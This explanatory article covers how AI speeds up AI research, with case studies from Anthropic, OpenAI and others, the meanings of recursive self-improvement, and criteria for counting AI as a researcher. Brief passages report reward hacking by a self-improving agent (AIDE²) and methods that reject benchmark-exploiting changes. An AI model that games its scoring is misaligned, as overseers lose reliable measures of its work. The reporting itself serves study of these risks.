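# How AI speeds up AI research, and how to measure AI's share of the work

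## What AI research consists of and where AI now takes part

AI research, which many sources call AI research and development (AI R&D), is the work of developing and improving AI systems. It includes engineering as well as science, so keeping training software running is as much a part of it as thinking up new methods. For most of the field's history, people directed every step. Since about 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have handed more and more of the work to those systems, first to chatbots that wrote short pieces of code and then to agents, AI systems that can run programs, read the results and continue working for hours. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the automation of AI research as the use of AI to carry out parts of this work. The definition covers everything from a model that suggests one hypothesis to a team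 of AI systems that does all the research.

If AI helps to make better AI, the better AI may help more, and this feedback loop could speed up progress. Whether it does depends on what AI research consists of and which parts of it AI can do.

### One improvement, from idea to training run

A training run shows a model enormous amounts of text and adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. The run that produces a company's next model uses a lot of computing power, or compute, so researchers try their ideas on small models first.

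Suppose a researcher has an idea about attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate the words of a text to one another. Standard attention compares every word with every other, so the amount of computation grows steeply as texts get longer. The researcher suspects that most of these comparisons contribute nothing and that the model could skip them, a technique called sparse attention.

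AI research starts with high-level planning, such as deciding whether to spend a month of a team's time on a particular question or on cleaning the training data. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight researchers and engineers about their work. In those interviews, high-level planning was among the parts that seemed hardest to automate, and although it took little time, a project's productivity depended on it. In late 2026, humans still do most of this planning. AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, according to the *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November. But *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026), which sorts the output of OpenAI's agents by kind of work using a task list from the research group Epoch AI, reports that high-level planning made up only a minimal fraction. AI can also help people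 choose between ideas they already have. Chan and colleagues point to an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks (standard tests of ability), and in some cases did so better than human experts.

The researcher then has to turn the suspicion about attention into an experiment that could prove it wrong. This means picking a small model, choosing what to compare it with, and deciding how much accuracy the idea can lose before it stops being worthwhile. Owen's interviewees disagreed about how formulaic this planning is, though researchers already delegated some work at this level, as when a student carries out an adviser's idea. Agents can now fill a role something like the student's. According to *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, people at the company supply the goal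 of an engineering problem but no longer need to supply the method. In one safety project that Anthropic published in April 2026, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and agents designed every experiment.

The next step is writing the code, which used to be the slow part. Someone had to write the new attention mechanism, fit it into the existing software and debug it. Epoch AI noted in its write-up of Owen's interviews that all eight interviewees remarked on how time-consuming engineering and debugging could be, while planning was quick by comparison. Owen also asked about this same example. Five of the eight thought that AI able to do tasks like implementing sparse attention would significantly accelerate AI research, while sceptics replied that the task was too simple or that unreliable AI would be of little use.

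AI has since taken over more of this step than of any other. Anthropic's staff first copied snippets from a chatbot, then used agents that edited whole files, and now use agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. AI's coding ability is uneven, though. Citing newer OpenAI figures, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running a model after it has been trained). A new attention mechanism eventually needs this kind of code.

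Running an experiment can be as simple as starting a program. For a large experiment, a researcher has to spread the job across many machines, check the logs for signs of trouble and work out whether a crash comes from the code, the network or a broken chip. Agents now do a good deal of this. Udinmwen reported that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the computers. Claude tried one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix in about two hours. Anthropic would normally have expected this to take two to three days of work. At OpenAI, several teams that hold office hours for researchers with broken experiments have seen attendance fall, and one has stopped holding them.

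Someone then has to interpret the result. If the sparse model trains faster but does slightly worse on long documents, the drop in quality could come from skipping comparisons, from a bug, or from chance. Owen's interviewees considered interpretation one of the harder tasks to automate, because it takes careful reasoning about an unfamiliar situation and a mistake can misdirect the whole project. AI systems already draw the charts and find patterns across many runs.

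There is some evidence that AI models are also getting better at judging what to do next in research. Anthropic took 129 moments from real working sessions in which a researcher had gone off on a detour, showed Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had turned out, judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. It preferred the model's step 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for the best model of April 2026. Anthropic chose moments when the researcher's decision left room for improvement, so the result shows that the models improved, but not that they have better judgement than researchers in general.

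If the idea survives, the last step is to decide whether to try it on a larger model and eventually build it into the core training run. A method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and a bad choice ties up compute that the company could have used for something else. People made this decision before there were agents, and OpenAI says that its staff still decide whether to scale up, halt or release a system, as well as setting research goals and choosing which ideas and findings to pursue. AISI also says that people set priorities and judge results, but its wording is so close to OpenAI's that its account may not be independent confirmation.

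People also step in during the work they delegate. In the six months before OpenAI's September account, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI calls its system an automated research intern, meaning that it carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The current system's main weakness is research taste, the skill of choosing which problems, ideas and results deserve effort. Anthropic also says that people keep an advantage in taste for now.

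### Four meanings of "faster"

A claim that AI makes research some number of times faster can refer to several different things, and the number can be large for one and small for another. AI research can be compared to a bakery, where the ovens are the compute, the recipes are the methods that researchers invent, and the test kitchen staff are the researchers.

*Algorithmic progress* is improvement in methods that gives the same capability with less compute. Sparse attention would be an example if it worked. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a lab doubles its training compute and also doubles the efficiency of its algorithms, its effective compute rises fourfold. *Experiment compute* is the computing power that researchers use to try out ideas, as opposed to training the final model.

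With those terms in hand, the four speedups are:

- *Task speedup*: how many times faster one kind of task goes with AI. A mixer that kneads in five minutes what took fifty by hand gives a task speedup of ten, on kneading.
- *Researcher speedup*, which many sources call uplift: the factor by which AI raises a researcher's total useful output. The test baker also has to shape, bake and taste, so the same mixer might let her try out only a third more recipes in a week.
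- *Research speedup*: the factor by which AI raises the rate of algorithmic progress. In the bakery, this is how much faster the recipes get better. If test loaves were already queuing for the oven, the mixer may hardly change it.
- *Progress speedup*: the factor by which the overall growth of AI capability rises, counting training compute as well as algorithms. The bakery's output grows through new ovens as well as new recipes, and a mixer does nothing to make the ovens arrive sooner.

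AI agents can supply research labour in bulk, but they can't supply the compute that experiments need. How much a shortage of compute slows research depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between the two, which is economists' measure of how easily one input can replace another. If researchers can think their way to the right answer with few experiments, extra labour makes up for missing compute and the elasticity is high. If every idea needs its own experiment, it is low.

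Some striking figures belong to none of the four. Anthropic tests each new Claude model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. By April 2026 the best Claude model made the code about 52 times faster, while a skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times faster. The 52-fold figure measures the speedup of the code, not how much sooner anyone finished a piece of research.

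### Recursive self-improvement

The argument that AI improving AI could become a runaway loop dates back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought people would never need to invent anything again, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

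Most of this follows from the definition, but the explosion depends on a further assumption, that each gain in intelligence brings a comparable gain in the ability to design the next system. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) notes that the philosopher David Chalmers called this assumption the proportionality thesis in 2010. If improvements get harder to find faster than the machines get better at finding them, each round yields less than the one before and the process gradually stops.

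AI progress could also keep accelerating without exploding. Exponential growth has a fixed doubling time, so growth is faster than exponential if the doubling time keeps shrinking. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that even this faster growth need not shoot up towards infinity by some date, though people often assume it must. Growth runs to infinity only if the time between one AI system and the better one it helps to build falls rapidly towards zero. This is hard to achieve when building each new system includes a training run.

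The loop in which AI helps improve AI began well before the point I. J. Good started from, a machine that already outdoes everyone at everything. It began with systems that do some of the steps and leave the rest to people, which is probably one reason why its modern name, *recursive self-improvement*, has no settled meaning. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, classified the competing definitions in a July 2026 note. Everyone they surveyed meant some feedback from what models can do to how models improve. For some, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, any such feedback is enough, so a coding agent that saves an hour for someone working on the next model would qualify. Others, such as the researcher Nathan Lambert, reserve the term for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic uses it to mean full autonomy, an AI system that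 designs and develops its own successor, and wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet". AISI likewise describes the term as a common name for full automation, with no need for human intervention.

"Recursive self-improvement" is also used in an older, narrower sense. Lermen, in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, argues that when Eliezer Yudkowsky discussed the idea in 2008, he meant a single AI rewriting the algorithm it was running on, not AI systems doing the research that leads to a new model.

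So two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has started. The feedback can also be strong without AI being autonomous. If people kept making all the large decisions while agents multiplied what each decision achieved, growth might be faster than exponential. Conversely, an AI system could build its successor unaided but slowly, because compute was short. METR's researchers stopped using "recursive self-improvement" in a technical sense and instead ask how strong the feedback is. The modern definitions all describe feedback in which AI helps to make better AI, which then helps more, and anyone who means something stronger has to specify it.

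### Speed and share

How much AI speeds up research and how much of the research it does are separate questions. METR (2026) found many credible claims that AI had begun to accelerate algorithmic progress, but no easy way to tell by how much. For AI's share of the work, GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites Anthropic's figure that, as of August 2026, AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal AI research work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

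There is no fixed relationship between AI's share of the work and the speed of research. If AI takes over a quarter of the work on a project, the gain could be large if that quarter was the bottleneck, but otherwise the project finishes no sooner. A lab could also speed up because it bought more chips, with AI doing no more of the work than before.

AI's share of the work also depends on what counts as research. In the sparse attention example, an agent might write all the code, watch every run and draw every chart, but the idea would still be the researcher's. An *AI-originated hypothesis* is a testable claim that an AI system proposed first, without getting it from a person or copying it from a source. A laboratory could hand nearly all its working hours to agents without any of them proposing such a hypothesis.

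## The routes by which AI can speed up AI progress

In the sparse attention example, AI speeds up progress by helping a researcher through the steps of a project. AI can also write training data for the next model or redesign a circuit in the chip that model will run on, neither of which requires the lab's researchers to work faster. These routes differ in how soon a gain reaches a new model and how large the gain can become, and people disagree about which of them count as research.

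### Doing researchers' tasks

On this route, a lab gives an AI agent a researcher's request and the compute to run, and gets back finished work, such as a debugged program or a completed experiment. The volume of such work has grown quickly. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because counting lines of code ignores their quality.

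Some of the extra output is also work that nobody would have done by hand. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors in Anthropic's software a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But nobody would have spent that long on those errors, so the fixes didn't bring the next model four years closer. They made the company's software more reliable, which has some value, but much less than four years of a person's work.

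When AI helps with a task, the person who asked benefits within hours. The work improves a new model only if the project produces something worth building in, and then only at the next training run. Until then, work can accumulate while it waits for people to check it. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if staff can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, and it already has an automated Claude reviewer check every proposed change. When the company ran that reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. This reduces the work for human reviewers but still leaves them to catch most of the serious mistakes. The other main limit is the compute available for experiments.

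### Searching for improvements against a fixed score

If a computer can score how well a program works, an AI system can improve the program without a person asking for each change. The lab supplies the program, an automatic way to score it and a compute budget. The AI system proposes a change, the computer runs the new version, and the system keeps the change if the score goes up. It can repeat this hundreds of times if the budget allows.

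In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch, an agent repeatedly edits the code that trains a small language model, trains the model for a short fixed time, and keeps the edit if the model predicts unseen text better than before. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works on algorithms more generally. Language models write variants of a program, an automatic evaluator scores them, and the models build on the best variants in the next round. AlphaEvolve can improve algorithms used to train the models it runs on, as the AI news outlet Transformer noted in *When AI starts writing itself*.

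The program being improved can also be the agent itself. An agent consists of a language model and the ordinary software around it, which manages the model's tools, its memory and the order of its steps. *递归自我改进* (2026), a survey on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, describes AIDE², a research agent that rewrote its own version of this software. It examined the code, proposed a change, and tried the new version on AI research tasks. A hidden evaluation determined which changes were kept, and each accepted version then carried out the next round. In eight days without human help, AIDE² found seven successive improvements to how it searched for solutions, used its memory and managed its context (the text a model can take into account at one time).

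The researchers tested AIDE² on four benchmarks that had played no part in the search, because an agent can get better at the tasks used for the search without getting better at anything else. These benchmarks included machine-learning engineering and weather prediction. The improved agent matched or beat a production research agent that people had tuned by hand. On another set of unseen tasks, its rate of reward hacking (gaining points by exploiting flaws in the scoring) fell from 55% to 32%. The underlying language model stayed the same throughout, so the experiment shows an agent making better use of an existing model rather than building a better one.

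When this kind of search produces better agent software, a lab can start using it the same day, because it needs no training run. A change to a training method takes longer, because the lab still has to test it on a large model. In the safety project that Anthropic handed to agents, the method the agents found did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

Checking is also expensive. In *RSI Tax*, a study cited by 虎嗅网, verification took between 75% and 94% of the cost of self-improvement. ELITE, a coding-agent method, is designed to avoid much of this expense. It lets several copies of an agent each try a different improvement, then reads their code and merges the compatible parts, without first testing each copy on full tasks. ELITE raised its agent's score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of software engineering, from 60.0% to 85.6%. Two competing methods scored slightly higher, but one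 took roughly nine times as long to reach 86.7%, and the other took roughly three times as long to reach 88.3%.

More efficient search doesn't help if the score is a poor guide to what the lab wants. Another method in the survey, RRSI, restricts how much an agent may change at once and rejects changes that seem designed to exploit a particular benchmark. It scored up to 6.0 percentage points higher than unrestricted search on the tasks it was optimising and up to 4.3 points higher on unfamiliar ones, so most of the benefit carried over. A person still has to choose a score that reflects something useful, and for much of AI research nobody has one.

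### Producing training data and grading signals

Language models first learn from text that people wrote. Later they also learn from their own attempts at tasks through reinforcement learning, which trains the model to favor the kinds of attempts that receive good grades. AI can supply both the text and the grades. Model-generated training material is called synthetic data.

Suppose a lab wants its next model to be better at programming. It can have the current model write a hundred solutions to each of ten thousand problems, then run every solution against a set of tests. The lab discards the solutions that fail, which may be most of the million, and trains the next model on the rest. These include correct solutions to problems that the current model solves only one time in a hundred. Without this filter, the next model would mostly learn to repeat the current one's mistakes.

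Many tasks have no test that can check the answers, so a lab can use a second model to judge them, for instance by choosing the clearer of two explanations. This is far cheaper than hiring people, but the model being trained learns whatever the judge rewards. If the judge tends to choose long answers, training will produce a model that writes long answers.

A model can also help decide what it should learn from past work. *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 experiment in 虎嗅网's survey, splits an agent into three roles: one does a task, another extracts lessons from the attempt, and a third chooses which lessons to put in a handbook for later tasks. The last two are rewarded for how much the handbook helps later, so the system learns which lessons are worth recording. On several benchmarks, the method did better on unseen tasks than the comparison methods.

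A lab can use new data directly, by adding it to the next training run or to a later stage of the current one, without having to invent a new method or adapt one to a larger scale. Transformer reported that, at the launch of GPT-5, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck said the model "foreshadows a recursive self-improvement loop", in which each model helps to generate data for its successor. His remark describes where the practice might lead and is not evidence of how much it had contributed by then.

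The usefulness of synthetic data depends on whether a model can learn what it needs without new data from the real world. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that the need for real-world data will severely limit the speed of progress. Ege Erdil, who co-founded a company that makes training data for automating software engineering, agrees. He said the world contains too much detail to reason out, and "you need to see it". Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, is less sure that this holds for AI research, because labs produce the relevant data themselves whenever their staff do research. Davidson's argument is stronger where a computer can check the answer, as with code or the loss of a small model. Synthetic data can't replace trying out a drug or a sales campaign and waiting for the results.

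A few researchers have tried letting a model edit its own weights, the numbers inside it, without training data. In an experiment called *Self-Rewriting* (also described by 虎嗅网), a model with 27 billion weights improved by 6.6 percentage points on unseen mathematics problems and kept improving for eight rounds. Smaller models gained nothing or got worse. This is an early result, and labs still change their models through ordinary training.

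### Making training and inference code faster

Two programs can do the same calculation at very different speeds. One may leave the chip idle while it fetches numbers from memory, or write out an intermediate result that it could have used immediately. An AI system that removes this waste lets the lab do more training on the same chips, without changing what the model learns.

Anthropic's training-code test measures this ability over time. Claude repeatedly rewrites, runs and times the code, and the result must pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup in May 2025, and Claude reached 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person reaches a 4-fold speedup in four to eight hours.

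But a lab can't expect its real training runs to become 52 times faster. The speedup depends on how much waste the starting code contains, and specialists have already removed much of the waste from the code that trains the largest models. Also, the human speedup of 4 times took less than one working day, and a person with a month would achieve a larger one. The rise from 3 to 52 on the same test is good evidence that the models improved, but weaker evidence about how much a lab saves.

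OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) uses a tougher baseline, code written by human experts. It describes tests of Jalapeño, a chip OpenAI designed to run its models. For selected parts of an open model called GPT-OSS, AI-written code ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster on the chip than the experts' code. The chip was new, so the experts had not had years to perfect their code, but these speedups are still much closer to what a lab could hope for in practice.

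Those figures apply to parts of a model, and speeding up a part does less for the whole. If a part takes up a fraction *f* of the running time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole program becomes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f* / *s*)

times faster. Suppose the parts that OpenAI improved had accounted for half the running time. A speedup of 1.8 on them would make the whole model run about 1.29 times faster. Even if they took no time at all, the model would run only twice as fast, because the other half would be unchanged.

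A lab can use faster code as soon as it trusts the code, sometimes in a training run that is already under way. Faster inference helps research as well as customers, because research agents and synthetic data generation both use inference. A chip can do only so many operations per second, which limits these gains. The closer the code gets to that limit, the less it can be sped up. To go further, a lab has to change the calculation itself, which is algorithmic progress, or change the chip.

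### Designing chips

Engineers describe a chip's circuits in code, which software turns into an arrangement of transistors and wires. AI can rewrite the code to make a circuit smaller or faster, and it can also help with the arrangement. Google has used an AI system called AlphaChip to help lay out several generations of its TPUs, the chips on which it trains and runs its models. According to Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, AlphaChip is trained on blocks from earlier TPUs before it lays out blocks for the new one. With each generation up to the sixth, it produced better layouts and handled more of the chip.

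OpenAI's work on its Jalapeño chip goes further into the circuits. The company reported in June 2026 that its models had accelerated parts of the design, and in November it published a fuller account, *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*. The figures come from a Chinese news report on that account, 凤凰网's *AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026). One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and produced its result in one clock cycle instead of two. The savings were smaller across larger parts of the chip. OpenAI estimates that its models' changes cut the area of the logic cells by about 13% in the unit that handles lists of numbers and by about 10% in the unit that multiplies matrices. Engineers can use the freed space for more computing hardware.

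OpenAI then tried its models on chips from AMD, whose designs were already heavily optimised. On important blocks of AMD's flagship graphics processor, the models improved a combined measure of power, performance and area by up to 14%. OpenAI says this was about a year of normal design progress in less than five months, which is a task speedup of at least 2.4 for that kind of work. AMD has put some of the changes into designs it recently sent for manufacture. It also confirmed smaller gains, below 10%, on blocks of its next flagship CPU.

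The Jalapeño chip reportedly took nine months to go from initial design to tape-out, when engineers send the finished design to the factory. OpenAI (2026) called this possibly the fastest development of any high-performance chip of its type. TechTime's *This May Be the Fastest ASIC Development Cycle Ever Achieved* puts the usual time at 18 to 24 months, which would suggest that AI and the project's other advantages halved it.

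However, the nine months and the usual 18 to 24 months may not start at the same point. According to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), a report on a talk by the chip's designers, the nine months began with the first circuit code, and the team already had a concept for the architecture in late 2024. Peddie, in *OpenAI’s Jalapeño*, dates the start of the project to mid-2024 and counts about 16 months to tape-out. If the usual 18 to 24 months include the work on the architecture, as TechTime's description suggests, 16 months is the fairer comparison and the saving is much smaller. AI also deserves only part of the credit for the saving, since OpenAI and its chip partner, Broadcom, also credit Broadcom's experience and the close cooperation between their engineers.

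Turning a finished chip design into a working computer also takes a long time. The design for OpenAI's Jalapeño chip went to the factory in November 2025. Engineers then had to test the chips, write software for them and build them into racks. In August 2026, OpenAI was planning to begin deployment by the end of the year. On that schedule, the project would take about two and a half years from its start to first use, with more than a year of that coming after the design went to the factory. AI can shorten some of the testing and programming, but it can't make the factory's machines process silicon much faster.

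Jalapeño's contribution to new models is also indirect. Axios' *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance* (2026) says the chip is not designed for training, for which OpenAI still depends on Nvidia and others. Jalapeño can help develop new models by running agents and generating data more cheaply, and by freeing other chips for training.

### Raising chip output, power supply and construction

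Better designs make each chip do more, but a lab can also get more compute by having more chips of the kinds that already exist. This requires building factories, data centres and power stations. AI could help by finding the causes of defects in a chip factory, planning construction, or eventually controlling robots that do the physical work.

AI already has an indirect effect here through the revenue it earns. OpenAI describes a cycle in which better models attract more customers, whose payments fund the next generation of infrastructure. This effect doesn't require factories to use AI. But the money can only buy what suppliers can deliver, and money isn't always the constraint. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, writes that OpenAI is currently limited by the power available in data centres rather than by budget or floor space.

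When power is the limit, better chips can reduce the need for new power stations. In OpenAI's tests on three open models, the Jalapeño chip did 1.5 to 1.9 times as much inference per watt at peak as the Nvidia systems it was compared with. The comparison used the chips' rated power, which excludes cooling and other data-centre equipment. Most of the gain presumably comes from designing the whole chip for one job, since OpenAI attributes savings of around a tenth to the circuit changes its models made.

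More efficient chips postpone the need for new construction but don't remove it, and construction is slow. A chip factory takes years to build and equip, and a large data centre may have to wait for a grid connection. Anthropic lists chip fabrication and grid expansion among the things that could hold back AI progress even if models keep getting better. Construction could speed up if AI and robots took over most of the physical work, including building more robots. Industrial output could then grow faster and faster, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) calls an industrial explosion.

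### Three feedback loops

Any of these routes can feed back into itself, because a better model can then do the same job better. Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of Forethought distinguished three feedback loops in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025). In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and code that labs use to make and run AI. In the chip technology loop, AI improves the design of chips, so that each new one does more. In the chip production loop, AI increases the number of chips the world makes. Data centres and power supply fit best with chip production, because additional chips need electricity to be useful.

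The loops act on different factors of effective compute, which is roughly

number of chips × computing power per chip × efficiency of the software.

Software raises the last factor, chip technology the middle one and chip production the first.

The software loop has the shortest delay because software can be copied. If an agent finds a way to train models with half the compute, a lab can send the new code to every chip it owns, and the whole fleet becomes twice as productive for training. The main wait is for tests and the next training run. A better chip design doesn't speed up the chips a lab already has. Suppose a new chip is twice as fast as the old one, and a year after its release a third of the lab's chips are new. The fleet is then only a third faster, and the lab also had to wait for design, manufacture and testing before that year began. Expanding chip production takes even longer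 because somebody must build a factory before it can make any extra chips.

Software, chip technology and chip production have different limits. With a fixed stock of chips, software can improve only until training uses the minimum computation needed for a model of a given ability. Nobody knows what that minimum is. It could be far below what training uses today, since people learn language from far less text than models do, but there must be one. Physics limits chip technology, because a conventional chip must use some minimum amount of energy for each operation, whatever its design. Chip production can grow until there is no more energy, material or space for factories and data centres, and AI uses a small part of the world's supply of these today.

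Because of these differences, progress could start fast in software and continue later through hardware. Davidson and colleagues argue that even if the software loop never takes off, or levels off early, the hardware loops could still produce accelerating growth, with a slower start. Davidson told Transformer that limited compute was "the strongest objection" to an explosion driven by software alone, since a lab can't run more experiments without more chips. He responds that AI might find ways to get more out of each experiment. Erdil is more doubtful and expects automating research to be useful but not enough by itself to bring enormous progress.

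The loops also differ in how many organisations they involve. One company could run the software loop entirely on its own computers, and outsiders might learn of it only when the company released a much better model. Chip production involves equipment makers, builders and power companies, often in several countries, and factories are hard to build in secret.

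## Which contributions count as doing research

An AI system that redesigns part of a chip and one that proposes a new training method can both lead to a better model sooner. Whether either is doing AI research depends on the definition, and people use at least five criteria. AI may count as doing research if it speeds up the work, does tasks that researchers used to do, comes up with the idea, runs the cycle of proposing, testing and revising, or does the work without needing a person.

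### One project, five verdicts

The same piece of work can count as research under some of the five criteria but not others. In a hypothetical example, a lab trains a small model on a new batch of text, and the model comes out worse at arithmetic. Mara, a researcher, suspects the order of the text is the cause. Most of the arithmetic came early, so the model may have forgotten it by the end. She tells an AI agent what she suspects, gives it a set of arithmetic problems as a test and enough compute for 200 short training runs, and goes back to other work.

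The agent first spreads the arithmetic evenly through the text, but the score recovers only halfway. It then suggests that the learning rate also matters. The learning rate sets how much each training step changes the model, and labs usually lower it towards the end of a run, so what the model learns last is overwritten less. The agent saves some of the arithmetic for the end, and the score recovers fully. It reports back after six weeks, most of which it spent waiting for chips. Mara asks for one more run on a larger model and puts the change into the lab's next training plan. She has spent two days on the project. She thinks she would have needed five weeks working alone, because she would have picked her experiments more carefully and run 40 instead of 200.

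Under the speed criterion, AI does research if it makes research go faster. This is close to what most people want to know, since a lab that progresses twice as fast gets its next model in half the time no matter who had the ideas. But it requires a comparison with what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe. Mara's figure of five weeks is a guess. If that figure is right, the agent delayed the fix by a week but left her more than four weeks for other work. Her total output probably went up, so whether the agent meets the criterion depends on whether one measures the project's speed or her output.

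The task criterion counts AI as doing research if it does tasks that researchers used to do. A lab can check this from its records, without guessing what would have happened without AI. Mara's agent easily meets the criterion because it wrote the code, ran the experiments and interpreted the scores. But the tasks that make up research keep changing. *Request for help with economic analysis related to AI forecasting*, an old forum thread about how much of AI research computers do, describes a period when designing an AI system means solving a lot of integrals, followed by a new design that needs none. The share of the work done by computers would then fall, even though people had not taken over any of it. AI also adds tasks, such as the 160 of the agent's 200 experiments that Mara would never have run, and counting these overstates how much of her job the agent took over.

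Under the idea criterion, AI does research if it originated the idea. The best argument for this criterion is that writing code and plotting results are only worth doing to test an idea. But it is difficult to trace where an idea came from. Mara suggested the order of the text and the agent suggested the learning rate, so each of them had part of the idea. Some labs already save their best text for the end of training, and the agent may have picked this up from something it read. A harder example comes from physics, where Mario Krenn's programs have designed experiments that no physicist had found, including a new way to entangle photons in 2017. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, write that people usually need weeks to work out why such a design works. It isn't obvious whether the program had the idea or the people who found the principle in its design.

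Under the cycle criterion, AI does research if it proposes a hypothesis, tests it and revises it in light of the result. King (2026) argues similarly in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that any break in the loop turns the system back into a tool. King worked on Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes in the 2000s. Adam held competing hypotheses, picked experiments that would distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and updated the probability of each hypothesis. The case for the criterion rests on that last step, because a guess can be right by luck, but a system that abandons a guess because of the evidence is doing something much more like research. Mara's agent did this when the score recovered only halfway. In a test described in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), however, agents did the engineering but persisted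 with approaches that had plainly failed. The difficulty with the criterion is that it includes very small cycles. A program that tunes the learning rate by trial and error also proposes a value, tests it and revises it, but few people would call it a researcher.

Mara's agent fails the no-person criterion, since she supplied the starting suspicion, the test and the final decision. An AI system that passed would settle the matter, because there would be no human contribution to weigh against its own. But the word "needed" in the criterion is vague. If Mara had approved the change without reading the agent's report, a person would have been involved but perhaps not needed. Der Spiegel (2026) reports a researcher's view that a truly self-learning system would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, but somebody would still have to give that instruction. *How Could AI Eliminate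 Humanity?* (2026) defines autonomous self-improvement more practically. Its definition allows some dependence on people, but anyone who claims to have achieved it must specify how much people were involved, and where.

### The compiler objection

A compiler translates the code people write into instructions a chip can run. Programmers once did this by hand, so compilers sped up research and took over one of researchers' tasks. Nobody concludes from this that compilers do research, so speeding up research and taking over a researcher's task can't be enough to show that a coding agent does research either.

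One could accept the comparison and conclude that computers have been doing research all along. The forum thread's original poster places AI systems on a continuum "from calculators on up" and counts the arithmetic that researchers hand to a machine as part of the research. Others in the thread add that "computer" was once a human job, and that a student with modern programming tools can write in hours what once took people with doctorates weeks. On this view, people stop noticing automation once they are used to it. That is probably true, but the claim that AI does research is much less interesting if it would also have been true of computers in 1960.

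A compiler makes many choices, although people usually say that making choices is what separates AI from a compiler. It chooses which values to keep in the chip's fastest memory and in what order to run the instructions, often better than a programmer would. The important difference is how much depends on the choice. Apart from bugs and small rounding differences, a program gives the same results whichever compiler translates it. If Mara changed compilers, her experiments might finish sooner, but she would learn the same thing from them. If she had used an agent that gave up when the score recovered halfway, the lab would have ended up with a worse explanation and a worse model.

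AI is better described as doing research to the extent that its choices affect what people learn. By this standard, even a program that tunes a learning rate does some research, because it affects which value the lab uses. *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) calls work of this kind the "easy problem", though it can be very hard. A scientist specifies the input, such as a protein's sequence, the output, such as its shape, and a way to compare the output with the truth. The machine then finds a function that maps the input to the output. Its choices matter, but the scientist has already decided what counts as a good answer. An agent that chooses its own hypotheses has more influence on what people learn, and one that chooses the question has more still.

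The compiler objection therefore rules out the speed and task criteria as ways to decide who does research, though speed and tasks may still be worth measuring. The objection doesn't apply to the idea criterion, and it applies to the cycle criterion only when the cycle is as small as tuning one number.

### Three disputed cases

People also disagree about AI that contributes to progress without running a project.

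| Criterion | Coding tool that speeds up a researcher | System that lists hypotheses for people to test | AI that improves chips or power supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Yes, if the researcher gets more done | Only if its ideas are better than those people already had waiting | Yes, after a delay |
| Task | Yes | Yes | Yes for engineers' tasks, no for AI researchers' |
| Idea | No | Yes, if the hypothesis is new | Sometimes, but the idea is about hardware |
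| Cycle | No | No, because people do the testing | Sometimes, within hardware design |
| No person | No | No | No |

A coding tool works like a compiler when it writes exactly what the researcher specified, but requests are rarely that complete. For example, a researcher who asks an agent to add sparse attention may not say whether the model should always be able to look back at the first few words of a text. The agent then has to make this research choice without being asked to, and the choice may go unnoticed even though it can determine whether the idea seems to work.

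How much credit a system deserves for a hypothesis depends heavily on how many it offered. If it offers three and one turns out to be right, it deserves much of the credit, but if it offers 3,000, most of the credit belongs to whoever picked out the right one. Picking well is hard to explain, let alone automate. Krenn's group asked more than 100 research leaders to rate AI-generated ideas. Krenn and Champion report that even with more than 4,000 rated ideas, they can't yet explain what makes an idea interesting.

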